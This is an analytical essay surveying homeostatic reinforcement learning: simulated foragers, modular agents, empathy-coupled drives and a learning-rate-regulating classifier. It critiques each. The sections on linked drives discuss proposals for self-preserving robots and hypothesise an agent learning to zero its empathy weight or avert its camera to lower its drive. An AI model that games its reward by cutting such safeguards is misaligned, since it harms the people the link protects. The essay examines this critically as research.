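These results are good evidence that a simple internal objective can produce complicated behaviour. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) say the complexity is "outsourced" to the interaction between body and environment. But in a simulation, the programmer supplies that interaction as well as the objective.

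### Changing the body and changing the weights

Biologists sometimes give an animal a single food with the wrong mix of nutrients and watch how it compromises. Some animals get as close as they can to the intake they would choose freely. Others eat until the excess of one nutrient equals the shortfall of the other. Still others meet their need for one nutrient, regardless of how much of the other they eat.

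Yoshida and colleagues produced all three patterns in their four-legged foragers by changing the metabolism without changing the reward. Foragers whose two nutrients ran down independently followed the first pattern. When a surplus of one nutrient automatically made up for a shortage of the other, the foragers matched the excess of one to the shortfall of the other, and when one nutrient stayed constant, they ignored it.

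The same reward can therefore lead to quite different long-term behaviour in different bodies. The match with real animals is less impressive, because the team chose the metabolisms to produce it. In a short precursor, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains foraging strategies* (2023), Arikawa, Yoshida and colleagues judged the first metabolism insufficient for the other two patterns and proposed two more to produce them. They also note that insects in swarms can follow one pattern and solitary insects another, whereas each simulated forager's metabolism never changes.

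In a further experiment, the researchers kept the first metabolism but changed the drive, raising the weight of the blue nutrient in steps to sixteen times that of the red. The foragers then tolerated larger errors in red, and their diets moved towards the pattern of animals that ignore one nutrient. A shortage of red was as lethal as before, but the foragers neglected red because it now counted for less in the drive. On some unbalanced diets, too few of them survived the test to give a usable average. This seems to me one of the more telling results in the literature, because the learned behaviour followed the weights even when they no longer matched the body's limits.

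The dietary tests also showed how a policy behaves after learning stops, because the researchers had fixed its parameters beforehand, as is usual. In training, blue balls had contained only the blue nutrient, but in the tests balls of both colours held the same mixture, which was sometimes mostly red nutrient. Foragers short of blue nutrient tended to keep collecting blue balls, which pushed their red nutrient further into excess. Real insects can learn over several hours which smell or colour goes with the nutrient they lack. The foragers could not, and their policy stayed the same even though the behaviour it produced was bad for the body.

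A policy with some memory might cope better. Yoshida (2025) points out that the reward is a function of the agent's successive internal readings, so those readings carry information about it. A recurrent network, which passes information from one step to the next, might therefore infer from the readings which choices have recently been rewarded, and adjust its behavior without any change to its parameters.

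### Ways of turning need into reward

In 2006 the computer scientists George Konidaris and Andrew Barto turned bodily need into reward by giving an agent several drives, each running from 0 for total dissatisfaction to 1 for complete satiation. According to *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021), the reward was a sum of these drives, weighted by priorities that changed over time. The priorities favored resources that were hard to reach, and each move carried a fixed penalty for every need the agent was not then meeting. The agent learned with SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from the reward and the action that follows. Laurencon and colleagues left the priorities out of their own model because an agent can learn which resources are scarce by exploring.

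Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, derived the reward from the aim of surviving many steps. The probability of surviving many steps is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one, so its logarithm is a sum over steps, which reinforcement learning can maximize. The agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilize their essential variables, in some cases from visual input. A reward derived from survival looks less arbitrary than one with hand-picked exponents, but the programmer still has to specify how the chance of dying depends on the agent's condition.

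In 2021 Yoshida and colleagues compared the definitions of homeostatic reward from earlier studies, using an agent that controlled its own limbs. Rewarding the fall in drive worked best, and the 2024 study with the two benchmarks reached the same conclusion. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) reported that a plain reward for capturing food did not produce homeostasis. This makes sense in an arena like the four-legged forager's, where the agent would earn a point for every ball it captured, even a surplus ball that killed it.

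A reward for the fall in drive and a plain penalty for being away from the set points have the same best policy as long as no agent dies, but they can be very different to learn from. Suppose a forager is half a unit short of both nutrients. On its reward scale, the plain penalty would be about 50 points at every step before a meal and about 41 at every step after it. The fall in drive is close to zero until the meal and then jumps to 9, which makes it much easier to connect the reward with the action that earned it. The plain penalty can also make dying attractive, because death ends the episode and the penalties with it.

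### Agents with one long life

In the simplest homeostatic models, the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. To avoid this, Laurencon and colleagues built an agent whose reserves run down continuously. The agent is placed in a square containing two resources in fixed places, and its set points are 1 for the first resource and 2 for the second.

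The agent trains two neural networks. One predicts how the agent's body and surroundings will change after an action, and the other estimates how much deviation will follow. The agent starts with the drive already specified. Both networks update after every step, and the simulation has no episodes.

The agent began short of both resources and wandered until its reserves fell to zero and below, which the researchers call a "shock state", then kept exploring. It was nearing its target for the first resource by 6,000 steps and for the second by 8,000. In runs of 10,000 and 14,000 steps, it stayed near both targets, mostly by walking directly between the two resources. Learning to do this was easier because one of the available actions was "go to the resource".

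The body also tires. If the agent walks too far without rest, it becomes unable to run and then unable to walk, and if it goes too long without sleep, it eventually can do nothing but sleep. This is closer to vulnerability than anything in the four-legged forager, because an agent that neglects rest or sleep loses actions it needs. But the researchers set the thresholds in code, fatigue is not part of the drive, and exhaustion does not affect the networks' ability to learn.

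In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) also gave each agent a single life, which lasted 30,000 steps on a grid. Each of four resources is most plentiful near a different corner, and the agent perceives only the nine squares around it. Each of its four internal variables starts at 0.5, has a set point of 5, and falls by 0.004 per step.

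The researchers compared two designs. One is an ordinary agent with a single network, which is rewarded for reducing its overall drive. The other is a modular agent with four smaller networks that together have about as many parameters as the single one. Each smaller network is rewarded for only one variable and scores every possible move. The agent adds up the scores and usually makes the move with the highest total.

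The modular agent reached its set points sooner. The ordinary agent needed a long initial period of random moves to do well, while the modular agent needed almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules help one another explore, because when one network has learned where water is and sends the agent there, the other three learn about that part of the grid.

In another experiment, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth variable at 20 halfway through the agent's life, far above any level it had encountered before. The ordinary agent's other three variables drifted from their set points and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept its own near the set point of 5. Dulberg and colleagues interpret this as robustness to unfamiliar conditions, but some of the difference probably comes from the drive formula. With their exponents of 4 and 2, bringing one variable from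 2 units short to 1 unit short reduces the drive by 3 if the others are at their set points. If the fourth is stuck 15 units too high, the same improvement reduces the drive by only about 0.03, so the ordinary agent got almost no reward for correcting the variables it could still control.

Their larger study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that modular agents also coped well with changing environments and a growing number of needs. The "selves" are the modules, but the word suggests more than the design contains. A module whose variable is stuck at 20 has failed completely at its only task, yet it keeps its parameters and its vote.

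These single-life agents cannot die, which matters for whether they have anything at stake. One of them recovered from reserves below zero, and another continued with a variable at four times its set point. Both kinds still learned to regulate themselves. So a simulated agent can learn to regulate itself without the threat of death, and good regulation isn't evidence that it faces such a threat.

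### Sensing the most urgent need

Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, tested how much it matters which need an agent senses most accurately. Their agent uses active inference, choosing actions to make its observations match its predictions and preferences, so it has no homeostatic reward. It forages on a six-by-six grid and dies if its hunger or thirst level reaches zero. Its air level falls on water tiles, but running out of air does not kill it. A fourth internal channel is a dummy that never changes.

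The agent reads the level of each bodily need through an unreliable channel. In the uniform version, every channel is right 65% of the time. In the attentive version, the channel for the need the agent currently believes is most urgent is right 90% of the time and the others about 57%, so the total accuracy is the same. Each agent had 100 trials of up to 60 steps on each of eleven layouts, with 32 repetitions.

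The attentive agent survived 41% of its trials and the uniform agent 20%. A third version, which sharpened its reading of the *least* urgent need, did worse than the uniform one. Even a planner that knew exactly how the environment worked survived only about 66% of the time. When the researchers withheld the sharpened reading from the planning stage, the attentive agent's survival fell by 20 percentage points. On easy layouts, an agent that always attended to hunger did as well as one that switched attention. When hunger and thirst took turns as the more urgent need, switching raised survival by 23.5 points.

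This is strong evidence that a simulated agent survives better when its interoception is accurate about the right need. But the researchers defined the urgency of a need as how far its level has fallen from full, and they also programmed the agent to prefer full levels.

### Where an internal reward comes from

Some researchers classify homeostatic reward as extrinsic, although proponents stress that it comes from inside the agent's own body. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, group homeostasis with extrinsic motivation because the reward for eating depends on finding food in the outside world. Their example of intrinsic motivation is curiosity, which depends only on what the agent has already experienced. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, which studies agents that can die, also calls homeostasis a "general,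 integrative extrinsic motivation".

These classifications don't really conflict, because one concerns where the reward is computed and the other concerns what it depends on. You can't tell from either one who chose the standard. Moerland and colleagues note that in animals every reward signal comes from activity in the nervous system, so all animal reward is internal in the first sense, including the reward a rat gets for pressing a lever that an experimenter set up.

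The designer's role is easiest to see when an agent also has a task. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes adding a homeostatic cost to the agent's task objectives. The internal variables could include energy and heat, but also the agent's uncertainty. The cost is multiplied by a number, λ, that sets how much internal regulation counts. If the scrap robot's owner set λ low enough, the robot would presumably run its battery flat for one more piece of scrap, because its objective would favor doing so.

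### Death and reset

When the four-legged forager starves, the simulator restarts it with the same policy and a new body, whose two nutrient levels are each within a sixth of a unit of their set points. While the policy still can't control the body well enough to find food, the forager dies about 45 times per batch of 300,000 steps, and training uses these deaths to improve the policy. Animals can't learn this way because, as Keramati and Gutkin remark, a living organism can't visit life-threatening states just to find out that the actions leading there are bad.

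Even when a forager keeps itself in perfect condition for 60,000 steps, or 50 minutes, the simulation then replaces its body with a fresh one, much as it does after a failed episode. The successful and failed foragers differ in the rewards they collected.

It is also hard to say what is at risk. The policy survives every death, so it isn't. Grimbly and colleagues' attentive agent died in about 59% of trials and each time kept what it had learned for the next trial. The body does end, but the forager's bodies learn nothing of their own, because all ten run in parallel and share the parameters that learning changes.

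Resets alone don't prove that nothing is at stake for the forager, because genes also outlast the bodies that carry them. When a mouse starves, copies of most of its genes survive in its relatives, and the deaths of countless earlier mice have shaped those genes, but starving is still bad for the mouse. The case for stakes then has to rest on the individual body, and the forager's body has very little that could make starvation bad for it. Its nutrients have no effect on its joints and its legs don't waste away, so a forager one second from death can walk as well as one at its set points. The simulator stops computing the body when a nutrient reaches −1, a limit that could have been set at −2 instead.

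The forager doesn't have a vulnerable body by Yoshida and Man's own definition, although they treat such a body as part of what homeostatic reinforcement learning assumes. Its nutrients run down unless it acts, which is a feature of precarious systems. But the network and joints that produce its actions would keep working without nutrients if the simulator didn't stop them.

Some training methods can eliminate a policy that regulates its internal variables badly. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes foragers whose networks come from an evolutionary algorithm. Such algorithms typically keep variants of the policies that score well and drop the rest. But the experimenters defined the score, which combines homeostatic errors with a penalty for movement, and the same procedure would eliminate policies that play chess badly if the score measured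 chess performance instead.

None of these studies combines a single life, learning during that life, and a death that ends the learning. Yoshida and colleagues propose training a policy in a general environment first and then putting one agent into a new situation, where it would continue learning from its own homeostatic reward. This could come close to combining all three, because if the agent died and nobody had saved a copy of its parameters, what it had learned there would be lost. Its capacity to learn would then depend on its staying alive, but only because the experimenters had chosen not to save a copy.

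### Which experiments would tell more

Changing the set points is one way to test where an agent's standard comes from. Dulberg and colleagues trained their ordinary agent with a range of set points, using ten agents for each. By the end of training, the internal variables had settled slightly below whatever value the researchers had chosen. This is desirable in a learning algorithm, and it supports the worry that any target would do as well as any other.

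The experiments kept the set points fixed during each agent's life. Changing them partway through would be more revealing. The four-legged forager would probably keep regulating toward the old value, because its fixed policy no longer uses the reward and its sensors register nutrient levels, not distances from a target. Laurencon and colleagues' agent senses its distance from the set point and uses the drive to choose each action, so it should start pursuing the new value almost at once. The forager's persistence wouldn't show that it had adopted the old value as its own, since a fixed chess policy would also keep playing the same way if someone changed the rules.

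Another test is to remove interoception. The nutrient study varied the metabolism and the weights but kept the two internal inputs. Without them, the forager couldn't tell hunger from fullness, because its network has no memory. At best, it might learn to eat at a steady average rate. Comparing its survival with that of the normal forager would show how much the latter's success depends on sensing need and how much on a generally good foraging routine. We would learn less from this test about whether the forager has something at stake, because even a simple controller like a thermostat fails without its sensor.

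A better experiment for that purpose would hold the reward fixed and vary what the nutrients do to the body. In one group of foragers, nutrient levels would have no effect on movement or survival. In a second, low levels would weaken the joints. Both groups would have the same drive, so any difference in what they learned would come from the consequences of hunger and not from the formula that scores it. The second group might learn to eat earlier, for example, to keep enough strength to reach the next ball. If the two groups behaved alike, the body's condition would be adding nothing to the effect of the nutrient numbers on behavior. In a third group, hunger could slow learning, which the forager's design rules out.

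## Simulated agents whose drive includes another agent's condition

One way to find out where an agent's concerns come from is to change what counts towards its drive without changing its body. Yoshida and Man did this with pairs of simulated agents. Within each task, they kept the bodies, the food and the learning algorithm the same, and varied only whether one agent could see the other's condition and whether that condition counted towards the first agent's drive.

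### Eat or pass

The simplest task is based on Frans de Waal's observations of brown capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. One simulated agent, the possessor, has food, while the other, the partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy falls to low with probability 0.1 at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. At each step the possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes the food, which sets the partner's energy to high. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both. A partner that starts with high energy and never gets food lasts about twenty steps on average.

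The possessor had four versions, named after the distinction in psychology between knowing how someone feels (cognitive empathy) and being affected by it (affective empathy).

| Version | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passes |
| Affective | No | Yes, at weight 0.5 | Passes often, without knowing whether the partner is low |
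| Full | Yes | Yes, at weight 0.5 | Passes more selectively, when the partner is low |

Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times and capped episodes at 2,000 steps. Episodes became long only when the possessor's drive included the partner's. Seeing that the partner was low made no difference on its own.

### Why seeing was not enough

The drive in this task is based on "preferred probabilities" of 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low energy. An agent's drive is the negative natural logarithm of the preferred probability for its current state, which is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In the linked versions, the possessor's drive is its own plus half the partner's, so a partner with low energy adds about 1.50.

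Suppose the possessor is high and the partner is low. Eating keeps the possessor high for certain, while passing gives it a one in ten chance of falling to low, which raises its expected drive from 0.05 to about 0.35. Without the link, passing is always the worse choice, because the partner's energy doesn't affect the reward. With the link, eating leaves a total drive of 1.55 and passing leaves an expected total of 0.37. If the partner is already high, eating is better, with a total of 0.22 against 0.37 for passing. This is why a possessor that can see its partner passes more selectively, while one that cannot has to keep passing in case its partner is low.

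One could have worked all this out before training anything. The experiment confirms that a standard learning algorithm finds the best policy for the drive it is given, which is useful to know but isn't a discovery about empathy. The weight on the partner's condition could also have been much smaller, since a one-step calculation shows that any weight above 0.1 makes passing to a low partner worthwhile.

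The reward gives a selfish possessor no reason to keep its partner alive, even though the episode ends for both agents when the partner starves. The reward is the fall in drive, so a possessor whose energy is already high and stays high earns zero at every step, and the end of the episode also brings zero. If the designer had added a point for every step survived, an unlinked possessor would have had a selfish reason to share. The finding that seeing the partner's condition does not lead to helping therefore holds for agents with no other reason to help.

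Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, removed that complication by letting the helper's episode continue after the partner dies. The helper is a small hand-written controller that doesn't learn. It predicts its own future internal states and picks the actions with the best forecast. When it can see the partner's energy but has no link to it, it eats the food. With a link, it starts passing food to the partner when the link's weight reaches about 0.91. At a weight of 0.95, the helper finishes with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. Helping disappears if Sanyal switches the link off or gives it a false reading of the partner's energy.

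In a second task, the controller has to carry food along a corridor. It helps at weights as low as 0.25 when energy runs down slowly, but no weight up to 1 saves the partner when energy runs down faster. So a link can make an agent try to help without making it able to. Sanyal acknowledges that seeing the partner's state could not have led the controller to help without the link, because nothing else lets that state affect its choices.

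### Carrying food and rescuing the immobile

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two harder tasks. In the first, the partner sits at one end of a row of five squares and the food is at the other, so the possessor must fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over. Each agent's energy has the same set point, limits and meal size as one of the four-legged forager's nutrients, but it falls by 0.003 per step, and the episode ends if either agent passes a limit. The linked possessors learned to make the trip even though eating the food themselves would earn more reward. When both agents are half a unit short, a meal earns the possessor 9 points if it eats and 4.5 if the partner does.

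In the second task, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and can gather, eat and pass food. An agent below −0.7 cannot move in this task. While both agents are mobile, each has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that drops it straight to −0.7 and immobilizes it, or about one accident per thousand steps for the pair. The injured agent then loses 0.001 per step, which leaves roughly 300 steps before it reaches −1 and the episode ends. In the linked versions, the other agent learned to fetch food and bring it to the injured agent, which could then move again.

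Here even an unlinked agent has some reason to help, since it may need rescuing itself later. The reason is weak because, with the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, only the next hundred steps or so count for much, and the chance of an accident in that time is about 5%. The unlinked agents did not learn to help.

The rule about immobility is the closest these simulations come to vulnerability, since an agent that lets itself run down will starve unless its partner comes. But the agent loses its ability to move all at once, and at −0.69 it still moves as well as it does at its set point. Immobility also doesn't affect learning, because both agents train a single shared network, which keeps improving from the experience of whichever agent can still move.

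Yoshida and Man did not run the field task without this vulnerability, so it is hard to tell what it contributed. The other two tasks suggest that helping doesn't depend on it. In those tasks, a possessor with low energy can eat, carry and pass as well as ever, and it still helped when its drive included the partner's but did not help otherwise.

### Reading a partner's expression

Animals cannot read one another's energy levels directly, so Yoshida and Man also tried a version in which the possessor has to infer them. Each agent displays an "expression", five numbers that a fixed neural network, the same for both agents, computes from its internal state. The possessor knows its own state and expression, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to estimate the state from the expression. It then applies the decoder to the partner's expression and adds half of the resulting estimate of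 the partner's drive to its own drive.

In the row of squares, the pair survived for an average of 2,147 steps when the decoded estimate entered the drive, and for more than 2,600 when the possessor could also observe the partner's expression or the decoded state. When the possessor could observe this information but it did not enter the drive, the pair lasted about 350 steps. A partner that starts at its set point and never eats takes 333 steps to reach −1, so these possessors were evidently letting their partners starve.

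More surprisingly, some possessors helped even when the researchers left the decoder untrained, with random parameters. Those pairs lasted 1,125 to 1,628 steps on average, with very wide variation between runs. Yoshida and Man say this needs further study. One possible explanation is that a random decoder's output still changes with the partner's energy, and in some runs feeding the partner happens to lower that output. If so, those possessors fed their partners because doing so reduced a quantity that did not measure hunger.

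Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, used a similar method without homeostasis. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses the same model to estimate how well the others are doing. The agents learned to cooperate in three games, including one in which some agent has to clean a river, for no direct reward, so that apples keep growing for everyone.

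### Linked drives as a safeguard

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. An obvious worry is that such an agent will protect itself at our expense, and their answer is empathy. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect good behaviour from a robot with "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others". Damasio still defends the idea, telling Crable in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

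The experiments support part of this case. Teaching a machine to recognize distress does not by itself give it a reason to relieve that distress. The possessor observed its partner starving but did not help, which is a simple version of how some people can tell that others are suffering and not mind.

However, the link made the difference, and it has little to do with self-preservation. Since the linked drive is a sum, the reward splits into two parts, the possessor's own homeostatic reward and half of the partner's. Giving an agent a share of another agent's reward is an established way to get cooperation, and Mohamed and colleagues show that the rewards can come from apples as well as from internal states. Sanyal denies that the link is just a social bonus, because in Sanyal's controller the partner's distress alters the agent's internal state before any action gets a score. That mechanism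 is different, but a programmer still sets the strength of the effect. Yoshida and Man's agents lack even that difference, since a partner's hunger raises a term in the possessor's reward without changing the possessor's energy.

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, an earlier version of the work, Yoshida and Man (2024) conclude that prosocial behaviour seems to need some motivation beyond each individual's own homeostasis. This is in tension with the hope, also quoted in Science News, that a self-preserving robot's basic goals would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed". The possessors discovered how to carry food but not a concern for the partner, so if the link between the partner's condition and their own has to be obligatory, somebody has to design it.

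### Who sets the weight

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided whose condition would count and how much. With a weight of −0.5 in the food-sharing task, the same possessor would lose about 1.47 by feeding a low partner, so it would do better to let the partner starve. A robot linked only to its owner would have no such reason to be considerate to anyone else. This is a sharp case of the wider dispute about norms that come from a designer, because changing a single number can make an agent work against the partner it used to help.

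The designer also has to decide how the machine will judge another's condition. Yoshida and Man's decoder works because both agents produce expressions in the same way, and they say that the method assumes some physiological similarity. Mohamed and colleagues note that when two agents have different rewards, the estimate measures the reward the judging agent would receive in the other's place. The scrap robot's motor has a set point of 40°C, so if the robot judged people by its own standards, it would rate a body temperature of 40°C as ideal, although that is a dangerous fever in a person.

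### Would an agent keep the link?

Yoshida and Man's agents have no way to change the weight, and their decoder learns only from how well it reconstructs the possessor's own state, so it doesn't learn to decode a starving partner's state as healthy. A more capable machine might have more options, such as a third action that sets the weight to zero. When the partner's energy is low, this action would cut the possessor's drive by 1.50 at once. Feeding the partner cuts it by 1.47, but the possessor risks going hungry and has to feed the partner again when its energy next falls. An agent that learns from the reward it receives would therefore learn to set the weight to zero.

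A designer could prevent this by computing the reward with the original weight even if the agent changed it. An agent that plans ahead and judges the future by its present drive would also leave the link alone, because it would foresee the partner staying hungry. So whether the link lasts depends on how the agent learns and plans, and on who can edit the weight. Including the partner's hunger in the agent's own drive does not protect the link, because the agent can then lower its drive by cutting the link while the partner is hungry.

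The link between another's condition and one's own drive can be cut without editing anything. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that if another person's suffering is unpleasant to us, we are motivated both to relieve it and to avoid noticing it. We can look away, decide that the person is unimportant or an enemy, or persuade ourselves that they are fine. A robot that reads distress from faces could likewise lower its drive by turning its camera away, unless it kept track of people it could no longer see. Byrnes thinks people sympathize with friends who are out of sight, but still avert their gaze at times. He attributes the exceptions partly to other drives, such as wanting to be admired for compassion. Sympathy also lets others manipulate us by faking emotions. The partner agents in Yoshida and Man's simulations could not do this, because their expressions were a fixed function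 of their energy.

An agent can gain by weakening the link even if it never minds the other's distress, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. In the usual version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a player values each outcome at the average of both players' points. Against a cooperator, it values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 2.5. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 2.5 and defecting at 1. It therefore cooperates with everyone, and a selfish opponent gets 5 points a round while it gets 0. If it became selfish too, it would get 1 point instead of 0 against that opponent, and 5 instead of 3 against another player who still cared.

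*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) simulates repeated games of this kind. Pairs with strong and equal concern for each other kept cooperating. When one agent cared much more than the other, the less caring agent exploited it. Predicting the other player's moves produced cooperation only when the agent also gave weight to the other player's points. The researchers fixed each agent's level of concern, so no agent could lower its own, but a company that judged its robots by the money they made would have a reason to lower theirs.

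## A classifier whose ability to learn depends on what it takes in

In Yoshida and Man's field task, an agent that let its energy fall too low could not move, but the network it shared with its partner kept learning. In the earlier *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built an image classifier that has no body and never runs out of energy, but can lose its ability to learn. The variable it regulates is its own learning rate, so a bad choice makes it worse at learning.

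The classifier uses supervised learning, in which a network guesses the label of an image, receives the correct label and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. Man and colleagues say their method resembles reinforcement learning but is not an example of it. The method is still relevant to homeostatic agents because its internal variable affects how well the network can learn, whereas a hungry forager learned as well as a full one. The idea is similar to Man and Damasio's 2019 proposal for robots made of easily damaged materials, except that the damage happens in software.

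### How the network changes its learning rate

During training, an algorithm calculates how each of a network's parameters should change to reduce the network's errors, then multiplies that change by the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 0.005, for example, a calculated increase of 2 becomes an increase of 0.01. If the rate is very low, the network hardly changes, and if it is very high, the network overshoots and may lose what it had learned.

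Man and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They assigned a decrease in the network's learning rate to digits from 0 to 4 and an increase to digits from 5 to 9. At regular intervals, say every 100 images, the network compares its current rate with the changed rate for the digit it has read. It tests both on recent labelled examples and accepts the change only if its accuracy would improve. A learning rate affects accuracy only through training, so the test amounts to a short trial of training at each rate.

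Suppose each digit raises or lowers the rate by a tenth, and the network's rate is 0.005 when it reads an 8. It compares 0.005 with 0.0055. If the higher rate would give 84% accuracy on the recent examples and the current rate 82%, it moves to 0.0055. If the next digit is a 3, it compares 0.0055 with 0.00495 and stays at 0.0055 if the lower rate does worse.

### Learning while the labels change

The network in *Need is All You Need* had two hidden layers between its input and output, with 80 and 60 units. Its learning rate started at 0.005. Man and colleagues ran 20 repetitions and also tried Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing instead of digits. For comparison, they trained networks with fixed learning rates and networks whose rates wandered at random.

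They also swapped labels during training. After a swap, the network might have to label every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3. Researchers call this kind of change, where the same images get different labels, *concept shift*. One condition had 500 swaps per *epoch*, or pass through the training data. If an epoch covers all 60,000 of MNIST's training images, that is a swap every 120 images, so the network sees only about a dozen examples of each digit between swaps.

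The homeostatic network did slightly worse than the controls when the labels were stable, and far better with 500 swaps per epoch. It also did well when the frequency of swaps changed during training, although it was slow to lower its learning rate once the labels became stable. One possible reason is that, with stable labels, two nearby learning rates give almost the same accuracy in a short trial, so there is little reason to accept the lower one.

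A high learning rate helps with shifting labels whether or not anything is vulnerable. *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift* (Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues, 2023) derives the best learning rate for a simple model whose target keeps moving, and finds that this rate typically rises when the data change. In one demonstration, the target jumps every 100 steps, and each step closes, on average, a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the learning rate. By the next jump, a learner with a rate of 0.003 has closed only about 26% of the gap, compared with about 95% at a rate of 0.03. The highest rate shown, 0.1, made the learner's path the most erratic but gave the smallest total error.

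A high learning rate reduces accuracy when the target stays still, because the learner keeps reacting to noise in individual examples. This trade-off would explain most of Man and colleagues' results. Any method that raised the learning rate when labels were shifting would have an advantage with 500 swaps per epoch. With no swaps, it would do slightly worse than a good fixed rate if it sometimes raised the rate by mistake.

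### Values with a hold on the system

Man and colleagues criticized earlier "homeostatic" systems because the values they regulated were arbitrary and did not affect how the systems worked. The four-legged forager's nutrient levels are a fair example, since they had no effect on how it walked or learned while it lived.

The word "homeostasis" also covers methods that keep a network's activity within preset bounds, as in Di Paolo's robots that adapted to inverted vision. *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (Hakim, 2026) describes a recent version with four tests for excessive activity, one of which is whether any unit's activation exceeds 4.0. If at least two tests are positive and enough time has passed since the last intervention, the method reduces every activation above 2.0 by 5%. Only half of Man and colleagues' criticism applies to this method,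 because the designer sets the thresholds but crossing them does change what the network computes.

Their own classifier also answers half of the criticism, which makes it an advance on the foragers. The learning rate has a real effect on the network, because a network with the wrong rate learns badly.

The other half still applies, because nothing about the shape of a 7 speeds up learning. Man and colleagues chose the digits' effects on the learning rate, and they could have made odd digits raise it and even digits lower it. By contrast, sugar gives an animal energy because of its chemistry and the animal's metabolism, regardless of what anyone decides.

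The standard for a good learning rate also comes from outside the network. The network has no set point for its rate and no drive that measures its distance from one. It selects whichever rate gives it higher accuracy on the labels the experimenters supply. After they swap the labels for 3 and 7, the network is accurate when it labels a 3 as a 7.

Man and colleagues write that accurate recognition is "desirable to the agent itself" because it guides the network's decisions about its internal states. In the loop they have in mind, recognizing digits helps the network regulate its learning rate, and a well-regulated rate helps it recognize digits. If each step really depended on the one before, this would be more like self-maintenance than anything the foragers did, because recognizing digits would help the network stay able to recognize them. The step from recognizing digits to regulating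 the rate is the weak point.

### What misreading a digit costs

A death cap poisons anyone who mistakes it for an edible mushroom. The text of *Need is All You Need* describes misreading a digit as hazardous in a similar way. In the pseudocode, however, the proposed change depends on the label the network predicted, even when that label is wrong, as if a death cap nourished anyone who believed it was edible. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the algorithm proposes raising the learning rate, and the rate goes up if the proposal is accepted.

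A misreading therefore only changes which direction the network tries next. The network tests each change before accepting it, so it usually rejects a bad change suggested by a misreading. It then misses only a chance to try the other direction, and a later digit will soon provide another. A misreading can even help, if the network needs a higher rate and mistakes a 3 for an 8.

The test also limits how much the digits can hurt a network that reads them correctly. A long run of low digits can't lower the learning rate unless a lower rate seems better in the trials. The digits would be much more dangerous if the network had to accept every change, or if it decided based on its guess and the true digit then determined the effect. In the second case, the network would need to read accurately to regulate itself, as the argument about desirability requires.

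### The missing control

The homeostatic network differs from both kinds of control in two ways at once. The proposed changes to its learning rate come from digits, and the network tests each change before accepting it.

| Network | What suggests a change in learning rate | Tests the change first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | Nothing | No |
| Wandering rate | Chance | No |
| Homeostatic | The digit the network reads | Yes |
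| Missing control | Chance | Yes |

The wandering-rate control shows that changing the rate at random is not enough. But a network in the last row would have the same ability to look ahead as the homeostatic network without depending on the digits. MNIST contains roughly equal numbers of each digit, so about half the digits lead to a proposed increase in the rate and half to a proposed decrease, much as a coin toss would. The coin-tossing network would probably perform about as well, in which case the benefit would come from testing learning rates on recent data and not from vulnerability.

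A network that could try both a higher and a lower rate at every check might do better still. Because this network depends on the digits, it can try only one direction at a time. That restriction could conceivably help by stopping it from reacting to every chance fluctuation in its trials, but the experiment does not test this.

Man and colleagues' claims about the benefit vary in strength. They write in the revised paper's abstract that self-regulation in response to vulnerability "confers benefits under certain conditions", and in the version of *Need is All You Need* listed by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that adding vulnerability "can confer some benefits". The first wording is easier to defend because it attributes the benefits to self-regulation rather than to vulnerability itself. They also acknowledge that they used only two datasets, reused data and did not compare their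 network with Adam, a popular training method that automatically adjusts how much each parameter changes.

Other researchers have adapted learning rates to changing data without homeostasis. *Adaptive Gradient Methods with Local Guarantees* (2022) describes one such method, SAMUEL, and an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, in which the algorithms had no information about whether or when the data would change. Such a method would be a much stronger baseline to compare with the homeostatic network than a learning rate that drifts randomly.

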